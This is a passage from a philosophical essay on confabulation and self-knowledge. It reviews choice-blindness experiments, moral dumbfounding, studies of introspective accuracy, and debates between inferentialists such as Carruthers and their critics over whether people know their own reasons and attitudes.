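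This is a better argument than the one about stockings, because it shows that many readers must have been wrong, even though no one can say which. An average difference of almost zero could conceal real effects on individuals if the description moved some readers and put others off. The two groups should then be roughly equal in size, but 86 per cent of readers claimed an effect in the same direction.

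In a similar study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. Their ratings of the film were no lower than anyone else's, but 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Other students watched the film out of focus, and most correctly said the focus had made no difference. The experimenter had apologised to both groups for the conditions before asking about their effect, which may have encouraged students to say the conditions had lowered their ratings.

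Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which details would matter were no better than the participants'. They allow that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say that a hidden influence may have been only one necessary part of what produced a response, so someone who named a different cause may have named a more important one. They claim that whatever access people have to such influences is too weak to give accurate answers a few seconds or minutes later, not that people could never report them accurately.

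### Swapped photographs

A group at Lund University found a way to show that a particular person's explanation of a choice was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) describe the experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected.

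The researchers excluded two people who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of these at the time, or 13 per cent. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and invited people to pick out the photographs that might have been swapped. Even when the researchers counted every swap identified this way, including those picked out by people who also chose unswapped photographs, the total was no more than 26 per cent. More time helped a little, but people who had unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces still noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps at the time. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed a swap.

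Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others said things like "I simply love this girl", or that she had a nice face. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as "because she smiled" when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices.

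The dark-hair answers must be false, since nobody can have pointed to a blonde woman because her hair was dark. We can know this without a comparison with other people or a theory about what really moves us. The researchers put an answer in this category only if every rater agreed that it referred to a feature of the wrong face. A remark about a nice face, however, could be a true report of why the person liked the first woman, repeated while he looks at the second. Such answers are plausibly confabulations too, but the swap doesn't prove it.

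Someone who accepts the swap is mistaken about which face he chose, and his mistaken reason may simply follow from that. If he thinks he picked this woman a few seconds ago, her dark hair is a sensible guess at why. He may once have known his real reason, but by the time he sees the swapped face, it is no longer available in a form that would expose the trick. If he still remembered choosing someone for her blonde hair, a dark-haired woman should surprise him.

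Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people confabulate even about choices they did make, because they explain choices they never made just as fluently. This similarity shows that an observer can't use confidence or detail to tell good explanations from bad ones. But it is only weak evidence that the two have the same origin, since explanations produced in different ways can sound alike.

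### A survey that reversed itself

Most people care little about which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

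The experimenter then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three now had the opposite meaning. The original statements were on a slip of paper that had stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page, exposing the reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to read private e-mail now found a 9 beside the statement that the state should be permitted to read it.

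People corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, nearly all of them on the spot, and usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of the view they had originally marked. Three raters judged from transcripts which position each person argued for, without knowing the original rating.

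Indifference does not fully explain why people missed the reversals. On the trials they missed, the reversal moved their stated opinion by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who felt strongly about a statement caught more reversals, but even for ratings at the very ends of the scale, nearly a third went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others, though politically active people caught more reversals on the topical issues.

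The swap again shows that the explanation is false, though less clearly than with the photographs. An argument for monitoring e-mail can't explain why someone rated such monitoring at the bottom of the scale. But someone who marks "disagree" may already have thought that surveillance catches criminals and given that less weight than privacy. When he mentions it later, he is citing a normative reason he really does recognise, and his mistake is to present it as the reason for his rating. The procedure also encouraged this mistake. After he read each reversed statement, the experimenter summed up his supposed view in a question such as "so you do agree that...?", and to say no he had to contradict a rating in his own handwriting.

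### Did they really fail to notice?

If people notice the swap and justify choosing the wrong face to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, they are playing along rather than confabulating, and the experiments provide little evidence about self-knowledge.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, conclude that people do detect the change but hesitate to say so, for cognitive or social reasons. They found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap. This measurement is valuable because it doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. But pupils also widen with surprise and mental effort, and a person's brain can register a mismatch without the person knowing what is wrong. The result therefore makes it hard to claim that swaps leave no trace, but it doesn't show whether people knew they were holding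 the wrong face.

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete et al., 2025) describes three experiments in which people saw signs that the experimenter was or wasn't competent. People reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This could be because politeness had kept them quiet when the experimenter seemed competent, or because they had sincerely trusted the experimenter to hand them the right photograph. An accidental swap is a much more likely explanation for an odd-looking face when the experimenter has been making mistakes.

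*Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* gives evidence that politeness doesn't fully explain choice blindness. People in this online experiment knew that some of the feedback about their choices would be false, and their task was to find it, but they still accepted some options they hadn't chosen. Johansson and colleagues, who discovered the effect, were sure in 2005 that most people would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look, so the effect may be more robust than they thought.

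The same experiment suggests that whether people detect a swap depends on how easily they can tell the options apart and how likely they think a swap is. To see how these could combine, suppose the face in the photograph someone is holding looks odd, in a way that is twenty times more likely after a swap than without one. If she thinks one photograph in a thousand gets swapped, the odds of a swap are still only about 1 in 50, and it is reasonable for her to blame her memory. If she thinks one in five does, the odds are 5 to 1 that there was a swap. She might therefore see the same thing in both cases but report a swap only in the second.

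People seem to check what they did as well as what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it by an incorrect action. This suggests that liking a face is not enough for people to recognise it as their choice.

The most striking change in detection came in 2013, when Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the photograph experiment but had a trained interviewer help people describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin's group took this to mean that people usually know little about their decisions but can get access to them by attending in the right way. A simpler possibility is that describing a choice at length fixes the chosen face in memory. The careful questions may also have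 put people on their guard. Either way, the low detection rates in the original experiment reflect how people behave when nobody prompts them to look harder, rather than a limit on what they can know. Nisbett and Wilson had foreseen that coaching might help, though they thought it would be "ecologically meaningless but theoretically interesting".

### Moral judgements without reasons

Hall and colleagues connect their survey to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and construct reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding", in which someone sticks to a judgement after running out of reasons for it.

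Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described moral dumbfounding in an unpublished manuscript of 2000, based on interviews with 30 students. The researchers wrote stories that ruled out the usual objections in advance. In one, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said that this was wrong. When they mentioned the danger of inbreeding, for example, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. Students typically gave up one reason after another but kept their judgement, and some eventually said that they couldn't explain it and just knew it was wrong.

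A student who says she can't explain her judgement is admitting ignorance, which C and Mara failed to do, so she isn't confabulating. Any confabulation would have to be among the reasons she gave earlier, and the interview doesn't show that those were false. She kept her judgement after giving up the risk of inbreeding as a reason for it, and Haidt infers that the risk wasn't her reason. But people often keep a belief after losing their original reason for it, and she may have had several reasons to begin with. The claim that her reasons came after her judgement depends on an assumption about how judgements ought to change.

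Royzman, Kim and Leeman challenged the evidence more directly in 2015. They found that many people didn't believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow. Such a person may object to incest because it tends to do harm, and she still has that reason after an interviewer tells her that the story involves no harm. After excluding people who had these doubts or who appealed to a moral rule, the researchers found hardly anyone who was truly dumbfounded. In 2017, McHugh and colleagues did get some people to admit that they had no reason or to repeat that the act was simply wrong, but how often this happened depended on how they measured it. Some people clearly do run out of things to say in these interviews, but that alone doesn't show that what they said before was untrue.

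The survey in the park is also a problem for Haidt's view. If a gut feeling settles what people think about surveillance or prostitution, a reversed statement should have felt wrong to them. Hall and colleagues point out that many people read theirs aloud and defended it without feeling that anything was wrong.

### When people get it right

Studies designed to catch mistakes can't show how often people are right. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead set out to measure how accurately people describe their choices, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Nature Communications). Across five studies with 1,144 people, they compared what participants said about their choices with mathematical models of those choices.

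In two of the studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine respects, including size, the quality of the kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. A standard model gives each home the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is how well the home does in one respect and each w is the weight the person gives to it. The researchers found the weights that best predicted each person's choices. They then compared these with the weights people said they had used.

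Some people don't add up all nine considerations and just take the bigger home. The researchers therefore also fitted models with various short cuts, and found that the full sum described only 40 per cent of participants. Researchers in older studies had assumed that everybody used the full sum, so they could have wrongly concluded that someone who truthfully said she had looked only at size did not know her own mind.

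Morris's group expressed each person's accuracy as a correlation between her reported and fitted weights, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in the other. It was 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Excluding people who used only one attribute, and so could score well just by naming it, lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. About half of the people choosing homes were in this group. People described their overall method less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it completely, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

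These people might have inferred their preferences from their own choices, as anyone else could. To check, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers were less accurate, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the people who made the choices were not paid for accuracy. People were therefore using something besides their visible choices to report their weights, and the researchers think it was probably introspection.

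The researchers described the task to 147 experts in decision-making, who did not expect this result. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. They seem to have drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the older experiments than the evidence supported.

Still, Morris and colleagues asked a different question from Nisbett and Wilson. Everyone in their study knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the questionnaire listed the possible factors, all of them sensible reasons to prefer a home. Nobody had to discover that a home's position on the screen had affected her choice. Someone could accurately report that she cares twice as much about size as about the kitchen without knowing that she favours whatever appears on the right. If Mara had voted on a hundred pairs of proposals, she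 might have been able to say quite precisely how much budgets matter to her, but that would not have helped her notice the effect of the running order.

### How often, and under what conditions

We have no good estimate of how often people confabulate about their choices in daily life, because none of these studies checked a random sample of everyday explanations. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations likely to produce errors, and experimenters who swap photographs create an error that hardly ever arises elsewhere. The swap experiments do measure how often people detect the swap for each kind of choice. The last row of this table comes from Hall and colleagues, and the other rows come from Johansson and colleagues.

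| What people chose or rated | People | Swaps or reversals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns on a screen | 20 | 19% |
| Women's faces on a screen | 22 | 32% |
| Men's faces on a screen | 18 | 37% |
| Women's faces in printed photographs | 118 | at most 26% |
| Moral statements | 160 | 47% |

These percentages are the share of swaps that people detected, and they depend on how many swaps each person faces, because someone who catches one becomes suspicious and looks for more. When the researchers left out everything after a person's first detection, the rate for women's faces on a screen fell from 32 to 20 per cent. People who missed a swap did not necessarily confabulate, since many of the explanations they gave for the wrong item were too vague to count as definitely false.

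The basic effect is well supported. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains, and that people may come to like the rejected item more. Shoppers choosing jam or tea noticed no more than a third of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* extended the work to younger people and found that a choice's relevance to them made no difference to the effect. The recent dispute is about why people accept the swaps and how much they register when they do. Grassi and colleagues add that detection varies a good deal with the details of the experiment, so no single percentage deserves much weight.

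The experiments show more clearly when people misreport their reasons than how often they do. People are most likely to be wrong when the real influence is something they would never think of as a reason, like the position of a pair of stockings. They are much more accurate when the influence is obvious and plausible, and more accurate still if they know beforehand that someone will ask about it. In the swap experiments, people noticed the swap more often when they had strong opinions, extra time or a reason to distrust the experimenter, but some still missed it in each case.

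In the studies of homes and films, people's accuracy in describing their own choices ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris's group couldn't find out why. They tested attention and reasoning, asked about experience with similar choices, and gave people questionnaires about how well they understood themselves. None of these measures, including people's own sense of their insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

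## Do these errors show that we know our reasons only by inference?

Mara's colleagues can only work out why she voted as she did from what they saw and what they know about how people vote. Inferentialists think that Mara, like everyone else, knows her own attitudes and reasons by the same kind of inference from evidence. On their view, she just has more evidence in her own case, such as feelings, mental images and the sentences she says silently to herself.

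Nisbett and Wilson supplied much of the argument for this view. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, gives a more ambitious version. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. People sincerely misreport their reasons.
2. Their mistakes follow the theories they would use to explain anyone else.
3. Confabulating feels no different to them from introspecting.
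4. The best explanation is that one process of interpretation produces all self-ascriptions, the true ones as well as the false.

Even if we know our reasons only by inference, we could still usually be right about them. Doctors infer what is wrong with their patients, and they are often right. Evans (2009), in *Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory*, goes further and claims that all self-explanations are confabulatory. But Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, point out that if every interpretation of oneself counts as confabulation, a person confabulates even when she deliberately works out what she must have been thinking last week. It is better to reserve the word for mistaken self-explanations, and to ask whether they reveal how people arrive at the correct ones.

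### Causes and attitudes

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgements, and know these processes no better than a well-informed outsider would. On their view, a person asked why she did something considers what would plausibly lead to it and reports that. If she has helped a stranger, she mentions the stranger's plight, because that seems the right sort of cause, but not how many bystanders there were. Since this claim is about the causes of choices and judgements, it is compatible with the shoppers' knowing which stockings they preferred.

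Carruthers thinks they had no direct knowledge even of that. On his "Interpretive Sensory-Access" theory, a single mental faculty produces all our knowledge of attitudes, both our own and other people's. It works only from sensory material, which in our own case includes inner speech and mental imagery that nobody else can observe. When Tom realises that he wants a cola, the faculty may have interpreted an image of a cold can, or a silent "I could do with a cola", as a sign of a desire. Carruthers accepts some startling consequences of this theory, including that hardly any kinds of attitude are conscious.

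Mistakes like Mara's, about why people prefer something, can't support this wider claim, so Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about what they currently think. He finds them in a long series of essay-writing experiments. In a typical one, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. The experimenters lead some of them to think they have little choice, and have others sign a statement that they freely agree to take part. Afterwards, only the students who think they chose freely report less opposition to the rise, or even some support for it, although their arguments are typically no better than the other group's. But if the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students who had called it important a few weeks earlier now say it matters little, and then report as much opposition to higher fees as ever.

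According to Carruthers, the student's "mindreading faculty" classes the essay as something bad that she freely did, which makes her uncomfortable. When she reaches the questionnaire, she silently tries out possible answers and picks the one that feels best. She then takes that answer to be what she thinks. If she had direct access to her real opinion, he argues, she would know that she was lying, which ought to make her feel worse.

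But the student may have changed her mind. Carruthers replies that the change occurs only if students get a chance to express their beliefs, and he sees no plausible way for a question about a belief to produce a new one. But many philosophers think people answer the question "do I believe that fees should rise?" by considering whether fees should rise, which is called the transparency method. A student who does this while feeling bad about her essay may judge the case for higher fees more favorably than she did last week. She then accurately reports a new opinion, formed under the influence of her discomfort. If she instead decides first that the issue is trivial, her discomfort goes away and she has no motive to reconsider the fees. This explanation fits the results about as well as Carruthers's does, and it implies that the student is not mistaken about what she now thinks.

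The swap experiments leave a similar doubt. Grassi and colleagues suggest that many people who seemed blind to a swap had been unsure of their choice and simply changed it when they saw the result. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) gives some evidence that the original attitude leaves a lasting trace. Most participants could reproduce their original ratings after seeing altered ones, and those who had accepted the alterations did so just as accurately as those who had noticed them. But a person can remember an old rating without still agreeing with it. Neither result shows anyone misreporting an attitude she holds at the time, and Carruthers's wider claim depends on errors of that kind. The evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's claim about causes is much better.

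### Whether the reported reasons are false

Even that evidence depends on the assumption that people in the classic experiments gave the wrong reasons. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) thinks they often gave the right ones. He distinguishes the considerations a person acts on, which correspond closely to motivating reasons, from whatever explains why she acted on them.

Sandis's example is Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit but whose grades vary with his mood. On a bad day he marks an essay down because he finds its reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though on a good day he might have found it imaginative. Moody is deceived about how stable his standards are, but he can correctly report his reason for the low grade, which is that the reference was pedestrian. His mood explains why he saw it that way. Sandis thinks that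 psychologists are wrong to call such an influence the "real reason" for what someone did. Something can explain what happened without being anyone's reason for doing it, just as BSE (mad cow disease) may be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying.

Sandis applies the distinction to some market research that the writer Vance Packard described in the 1950s. Researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes to try for a few weeks. The women complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and many said that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty. They liked the detergent in the third box, whose colours the researchers considered well balanced. According to Sandis, the packaging explains why the women thought one detergent was better, and its supposed superiority was their reason for preferring it. So they stated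 their reason correctly, even though they were mistaken about the detergent. This is convincing because they had weeks to form a false impression before anyone asked them about it.

Sandis thinks that something similar happened with the stockings, and that a pair's position made it seem smoother. The first of Keeling's three replies is that this reading is uncharitable, because it is odd to suppose that people saw differences between identical items from the start, when they may have come to see them only later. But the housewives did see differences between identical detergents, so the idea isn't so odd, though the shoppers had far less time. Keeling also says that even if sheerness was a shopper's motivating reason, she gave it too much weight in her explanation. Nisbett later allowed that the shoppers may have had the reasons they cited, but insisted that their causal analysis was incomplete.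 With this second reply, Keeling concedes most of what Sandis wants, since a person can know her reason without knowing everything that contributed to her choice.

Keeling's remaining reply is the strongest. Sandis accepts that other experiments, including the one with swapped photographs, show confabulation. Someone who chose a blonde woman did not do so because of her dark hair, whatever explains why hair matters to them. Sandis's defence doesn't help Mara either, because she hadn't thought about the budgets before she voted. So people do misreport their motivating reasons, even if Sandis is right about the shoppers.

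### Whether the errors follow a pattern

A direct method of knowing oneself could also be unreliable, so mistakes alone would not show that people know themselves by interpretation. Carruthers therefore claims that people's mistakes about themselves closely parallel their mistakes about others. Andreotta, in *Confabulation and Introspection*, accepts that people sometimes ascribe to themselves beliefs and intentions they don't have. But after examining work on choice blindness, priming and split-brain patients, he concludes that the patterns Carruthers finds in the errors do not exist.

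If Mara knew her own mind only by interpreting evidence, she should tend to go wrong where an observer with the same evidence would. Some cases do look like this. Anyone who had seen only the chicken's claw and P.S.'s hand on the shovel might also have given the chicken shed as the explanation. Andreotta's flat denial may therefore go too far. But the people in Morris and colleagues' studies described their own choices better than observers did. An inferentialist can attribute this to private evidence, such as inner speech, and may be right. But he can say the same whenever people know themselves better than observers do, so such comparisons can hardly ever count against him.

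Keeling thinks that people mistakenly ascribe motivating reasons to themselves more readily than to others, which we would not expect if the same process produced both kinds of ascription. She also points out that private evidence can count against having a reason. A shopper may not remember comparing the knits, and the pairs may look the same to her now. If the shopper is weighing evidence about herself, inferentialists need to explain why she ignores this evidence.

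Even if the errors do follow people's ideas about what is plausible, inference may not be the only explanation. The philosopher Ryan Cox (not Bortolotti's co-author) argued in 2018 that Nisbett and Wilson had overlooked another, in which people can know without inference why they act and think as they do. Keeling describes a method that could make this possible. To find out why you believe that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, you consider the reasons to believe it, and answer that a reliable website says so. In doing this, you think about Nicaragua rather than about what usually makes people believe things.

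A shopper who used this method would ask herself what was good about the pair she had picked. She would mention the knit or the sheerness, and never the position, because being on the right does not make a pair of stockings better. These are the answers Nisbett and Wilson collected, but she would have reached them without applying any theory about shoppers. If she had really preferred a pair for its knit, the same method would have given her the correct answer. So we cannot tell from the plausibility of people's answers which method they used.

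Because the method involves looking only for good reasons, Tom would cite the caffeine whether or not it had made him want a cola. The method can therefore provide knowledge only where people usually act on the reasons they recognise. That may be true of most carefully considered beliefs, but it is less likely to be true of snap choices between similar things.

### Whether confabulating feels like introspecting

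Carruthers explains why interpreting ourselves would not feel like interpretation. He thinks the mindreading faculty contains two rules of thumb: if someone thinks she is in a certain mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks she isn't, she isn't. When we interpret another person's words, we sometimes wonder whether he is lying or we have misunderstood him. With our own words, the rules make us accept the first interpretation that comes to mind, so we never notice that we have made one.

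Fiala and Nichols object that confabulators often don't sound like people reporting something obvious. In one experiment, people who believed a pill was causing their symptoms accepted stronger electric shocks than others did. When the experimenter asked why, an answer that Nisbett and Wilson considered typical began "Gee, I don't really know". In another shock experiment, a typical answer was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down". The psychologist Thalia Wheatley told Fiala and Nichols that people who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion usually say "I don't know" before they offer an explanation. In a film of Joe, the split-brain patient who drew the cowboy hat, his right hemisphere sees a saw and his left hemisphere sees a hammer. His left hand draws a saw. He says he saw a hammer, and when Gazzaniga asks why he drew the saw, he says he doesn't know.

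Fiala and Nichols admit that these are anecdotes, and they called for controlled studies. One later experiment goes against them. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) studied the choice-blindness effect and reported their finding in the title, *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*. The "internal variables" are the signals within a person that favour one option over another. When these are weak, a false cue from outside can lead people to confabulate with great confidence. This fits the results with the Lund photographs, where raters judged explanations of swapped faces to be as confident as explanations of real choices.

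Differences between the situations may account for the conflict. An experimenter who asks someone why she took more shock than average has already told her that her behaviour was odd. Joe could see a drawing of a saw that didn't match what he remembered seeing. People naturally hesitate when they face an obvious puzzle. A person holding a photograph that he believes he chose sees no puzzle, and he has an attractive face in front of him to describe. If this is right, hesitation shows that someone has noticed something strange, and we can't expect it in confabulation generally. Also, some of the hesitant answers don't count as confabulations by Hirstein's definition, which requires the confabulator to be confident.

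Fiala and Nichols also object that nobody had asked the people in these experiments whether they thought they were introspecting or inferring. High confidence does not answer this objection, because people can be entirely confident of an inference. Someone who sees wet pavements and dripping trees is sure that it has rained, and knows that she inferred it. So Rebouillat and colleagues' finding weakens the case for thinking that confabulators are typically unsure, but it does not show that confabulating feels like introspecting.

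### From some self-ascriptions to all of them

Many defenders of introspection accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but think this is a fallback from a direct method that we normally use. They attribute confabulations to the fallback. Carruthers replies that they can't say when people use which method. Many confabulations concern ordinary thoughts that people had moments earlier, when they should have been paying attention. If direct access ever works, it should work in those cases.

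Keeling agrees that this is a difficulty. Keeling finds it implausible to answer that people avoid the direct method when it would reveal that they had no reason, since they would already have to recognise this at some level. An explanation like Cox's does better here because it doesn't require people to switch methods. On this explanation, the shopper considers what is good about the stockings whether or not that was why she preferred them.

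We could also draw the line simply, by saying that we have direct access to our attitudes but not to their causes. Carruthers rejects this because he thinks people also confabulate their attitudes, but his evidence is the essay-writing experiments and others like them. If the students changed their minds, those experiments give him no reason to reject the line.

Keeling tentatively suggests a compromise. The brain makes many unconscious inferences to turn patterns of light into a view of a table, yet the person who sees the table doesn't infer that it is there. Perhaps self-knowledge is similar, in that the brain makes inferences but the person doesn't. Carruthers answers that, on the traditional view, we know our own minds in a very different way from other people's. If the same mechanism gives us both kinds of knowledge, that difference disappears, however direct self-knowledge may feel.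 He is right, but only if the mechanism is the same, and the disputed pattern of errors was supposed to show that it is.

The first commentator on Carruthers's essay suspects that interpretation alone could never give us knowledge of our own beliefs. Suppose I hear myself say in inner speech, "University fees should not be raised." To conclude that I believe it, I seem to need evidence that I usually believe what I say to myself, and it is hard to see how I could have gathered that evidence without some other way of knowing my beliefs. But the same reasoning would show that we can't learn what other people believe from what they say, since we can't check their beliefs directly either. We can learn this, partly because what people say fits with what they go on to do. I could check my inner speech in the same way, for example by seeing whether I sign a petition against raising fees. So the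 objection doesn't refute inferentialism. The errors make it very likely that some explanations people give of themselves are guesses about what would be plausible, but they don't establish the inferentialist claim that people learn everything about their own minds this way.

### What undetectable errors do to true reports

The philosopher Robin Scaife argued in 2014 that confabulation gives us grounds to doubt all our explanations, including the correct ones, because we can't tell which are confabulated. He was replying to defenders of introspection, who often say that confabulation is fairly rare. His argument doesn't depend on inferentialism, since it would also apply to someone who used a direct but unreliable method and couldn't tell when it had failed.

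Even if people cannot tell which of their explanations are confabulated, how confident they should be in each one depends on how often they confabulate. Suppose Mara explains 100 of her choices in a month and confabulates 20 of the explanations. Suppose also that these 20 are all false and the other 80 are all true, and that she knows the proportions but cannot tell which explanations are which. If she used to be 98 per cent confident in each explanation, she should now be 80 per cent confident. This is a substantial drop, but she should still think each one much more likely true than false. If she confabulated only one explanation in a hundred, she should be 99 per cent confident, slightly more than she was before.

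Scaife's argument is stronger if it concerns knowledge and not just confidence. Suppose someone takes a thermometer from a drawer of 100 that look alike, 20 of which are faulty. She happens to pick a good one, and it reads 18 degrees. She is right about the temperature, and it is reasonable for her to bet on it, but many people would hesitate to say that she knows it, because she could easily have picked a faulty one. If Mara's explanations are like this, even the 80 correct ones may not be knowledge.

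Mara might be able to tell the good cases from the bad ones by the conditions in which she chose, though the comparison assumes that nothing separates them. Suppose 25 of her explanations, including 15 of her 20 confabulations, concern choices she made without much thought between very similar options. The rest concern choices where she had a clear preference and had thought about it beforehand.

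| Kind of choice | Explanations | Confabulated | Chance that an explanation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar options, little thought | 25 | 15 | 40% |
| Clear preference, some thought | 75 | 5 | 93% |
| All choices | 100 | 20 | 80% |

The overall share of confabulations is still 20 per cent, but Mara should no longer be 80 per cent confident in every explanation. She should think that her account of a hasty choice between near-equals is probably wrong, and she can trust her account of a considered one almost as much as she did before. She only needs to remember whether she had thought about the choice, even if the explanations feel the same. In the case of her vote, she could have realised that she hadn't looked at the budgets.

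Real errors seem to cluster in roughly this way. Grassi and colleagues found that people who were confident about their decisions reported more swaps, and the confabulations that Rebouillat and colleagues describe arise when little within the person favours either option. But their finding also suggests that sounding sure of an explanation is a poor sign that it is true, so Mara should look at how she chose rather than how sure she feels of her explanation.

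The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. That should make Mara more cautious, but she can still be fairly confident in her explanations. For example, if she thought it equally likely that she confabulates 5 per cent or 50 per cent of them, the average would be 27.5 per cent, so she should be 72.5 per cent confident in an explanation she knows nothing else about.

A harder problem for Mara is that some hidden influences may work even in conditions where people's explanations of themselves seem reliable. A recruiter might spend an hour on two applications and form a clear preference without realising that one applicant's surname made him read her application more generously. By Mara's test, his explanation of that preference counts as reliable. He could find the mistake only through outside evidence, such as a comparison of his decisions on many similar applications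 with different names.

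## Does rationality require knowing one's own mind?

The recruiter doesn't know that a surname swayed him. People are ignorant of many facts about themselves, such as their blood group, without being any less rational. But several philosophers think ignorance of one's own attitudes is different, because a thinker who can't tell what she believes, or why, fails to meet a requirement of rationality.

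### Four possible requirements

Suppose Mara believes that the last bus leaves at eleven, because she read it on the timetable at the stop. A requirement of self-knowledge might demand any of four things:

- that she know that she believes it;
- that she be able to know this, for example by thinking about it when somebody asks;
- that she know why she believes it, which here means knowing that the timetable is her reason;
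- that she be able to answer for the belief, by defending it when someone challenges it or giving it up if she can't.

Rationality can hardly require Mara to know all her beliefs. To know that she believes something about the bus, she needs a further belief about herself. She would then have to know that she has that belief too, and so on without end. Most of the arguments are therefore for a weaker claim, that a rational person must be able to know what she believes.

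Knowing why one has an attitude is also different from being able to defend it. Tom could defend wanting a cola by mentioning the caffeine, even though that wasn't his reason. Carl, a character in Keeling's *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating* (2022), has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which makes him believe that the table in front of him is dirty. He can say where the belief comes from, but he can't defend it.

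Many defenders of such requirements are agentialists, who think that we know our attitudes because we are rational agents who can form them and answer for them. Their opponents are empiricists, who think that self-knowledge has the same sort of support as other knowledge, such as evidence or a reliable process. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, stresses that the two sides can agree about how people find out what they believe, but disagree about what makes the result knowledge.

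### A rational person who cannot look inward

Sydney Shoemaker imagined a "self-blind" person, who has the concept of belief and reasons as well as anyone but has no introspective awareness of her own mental states. He argued that such a person is impossible. If introspection worked like eyesight, self-blind people should be possible, just as blind people are.

One of Shoemaker's arguments, a theme of *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge* (1995), starts from an observation by the philosopher G. E. Moore. It would be absurd for me to say "It is raining but I don't believe it", although the sentence doesn't contradict itself. If it is raining while I am in a windowless room and think it is dry outside, somebody else can truly say that it is raining but I don't believe it.

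Suppose Nadia is self-blind. She is rational and understands English, so she can see that Moore's sentence would be absurd. When someone asks her whether it is raining, she looks out of the window and says yes. When someone asks whether she believes it is raining, she realises that answering "no" would commit her to the absurd sentence, so she says yes again. If she does this with all her beliefs, she will talk about them exactly as other people do about theirs. Shoemaker concludes that we would have no reason to call her self-blind.

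Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, replies that Shoemaker has confused introspective awareness with self-knowledge. A self-blind person could still learn what she believes from the kind of evidence other people have about her. Nadia could reason that people who look out at the rain usually believe it is raining, and that she has just looked out at the rain. She would then give the same answers as everyone else without introspecting. Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, points out that we can know about beliefs that have made no relevant difference to our behaviour. This is a good objection to the view that we learn our beliefs by watching what we do, but Nadia could avoid it because she is reasoning from what was in front of her.

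Other philosophers use Moore's sentence to argue directly for a requirement to know one's own mind. They say that if it weren't irrational to fail to know one's own beliefs, it wouldn't be irrational to believe the sentence. Barnett's *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* examines several ways of developing this argument and finds that none succeeds. One difficulty is that we can explain what is wrong with believing the sentence without any such requirement. Anyone who believes all of it believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false, so her belief can't be true while she holds it. Someone who believes that it is raining but has no opinion about whether she believes it isn't making that mistake, because she is only missing a fact.

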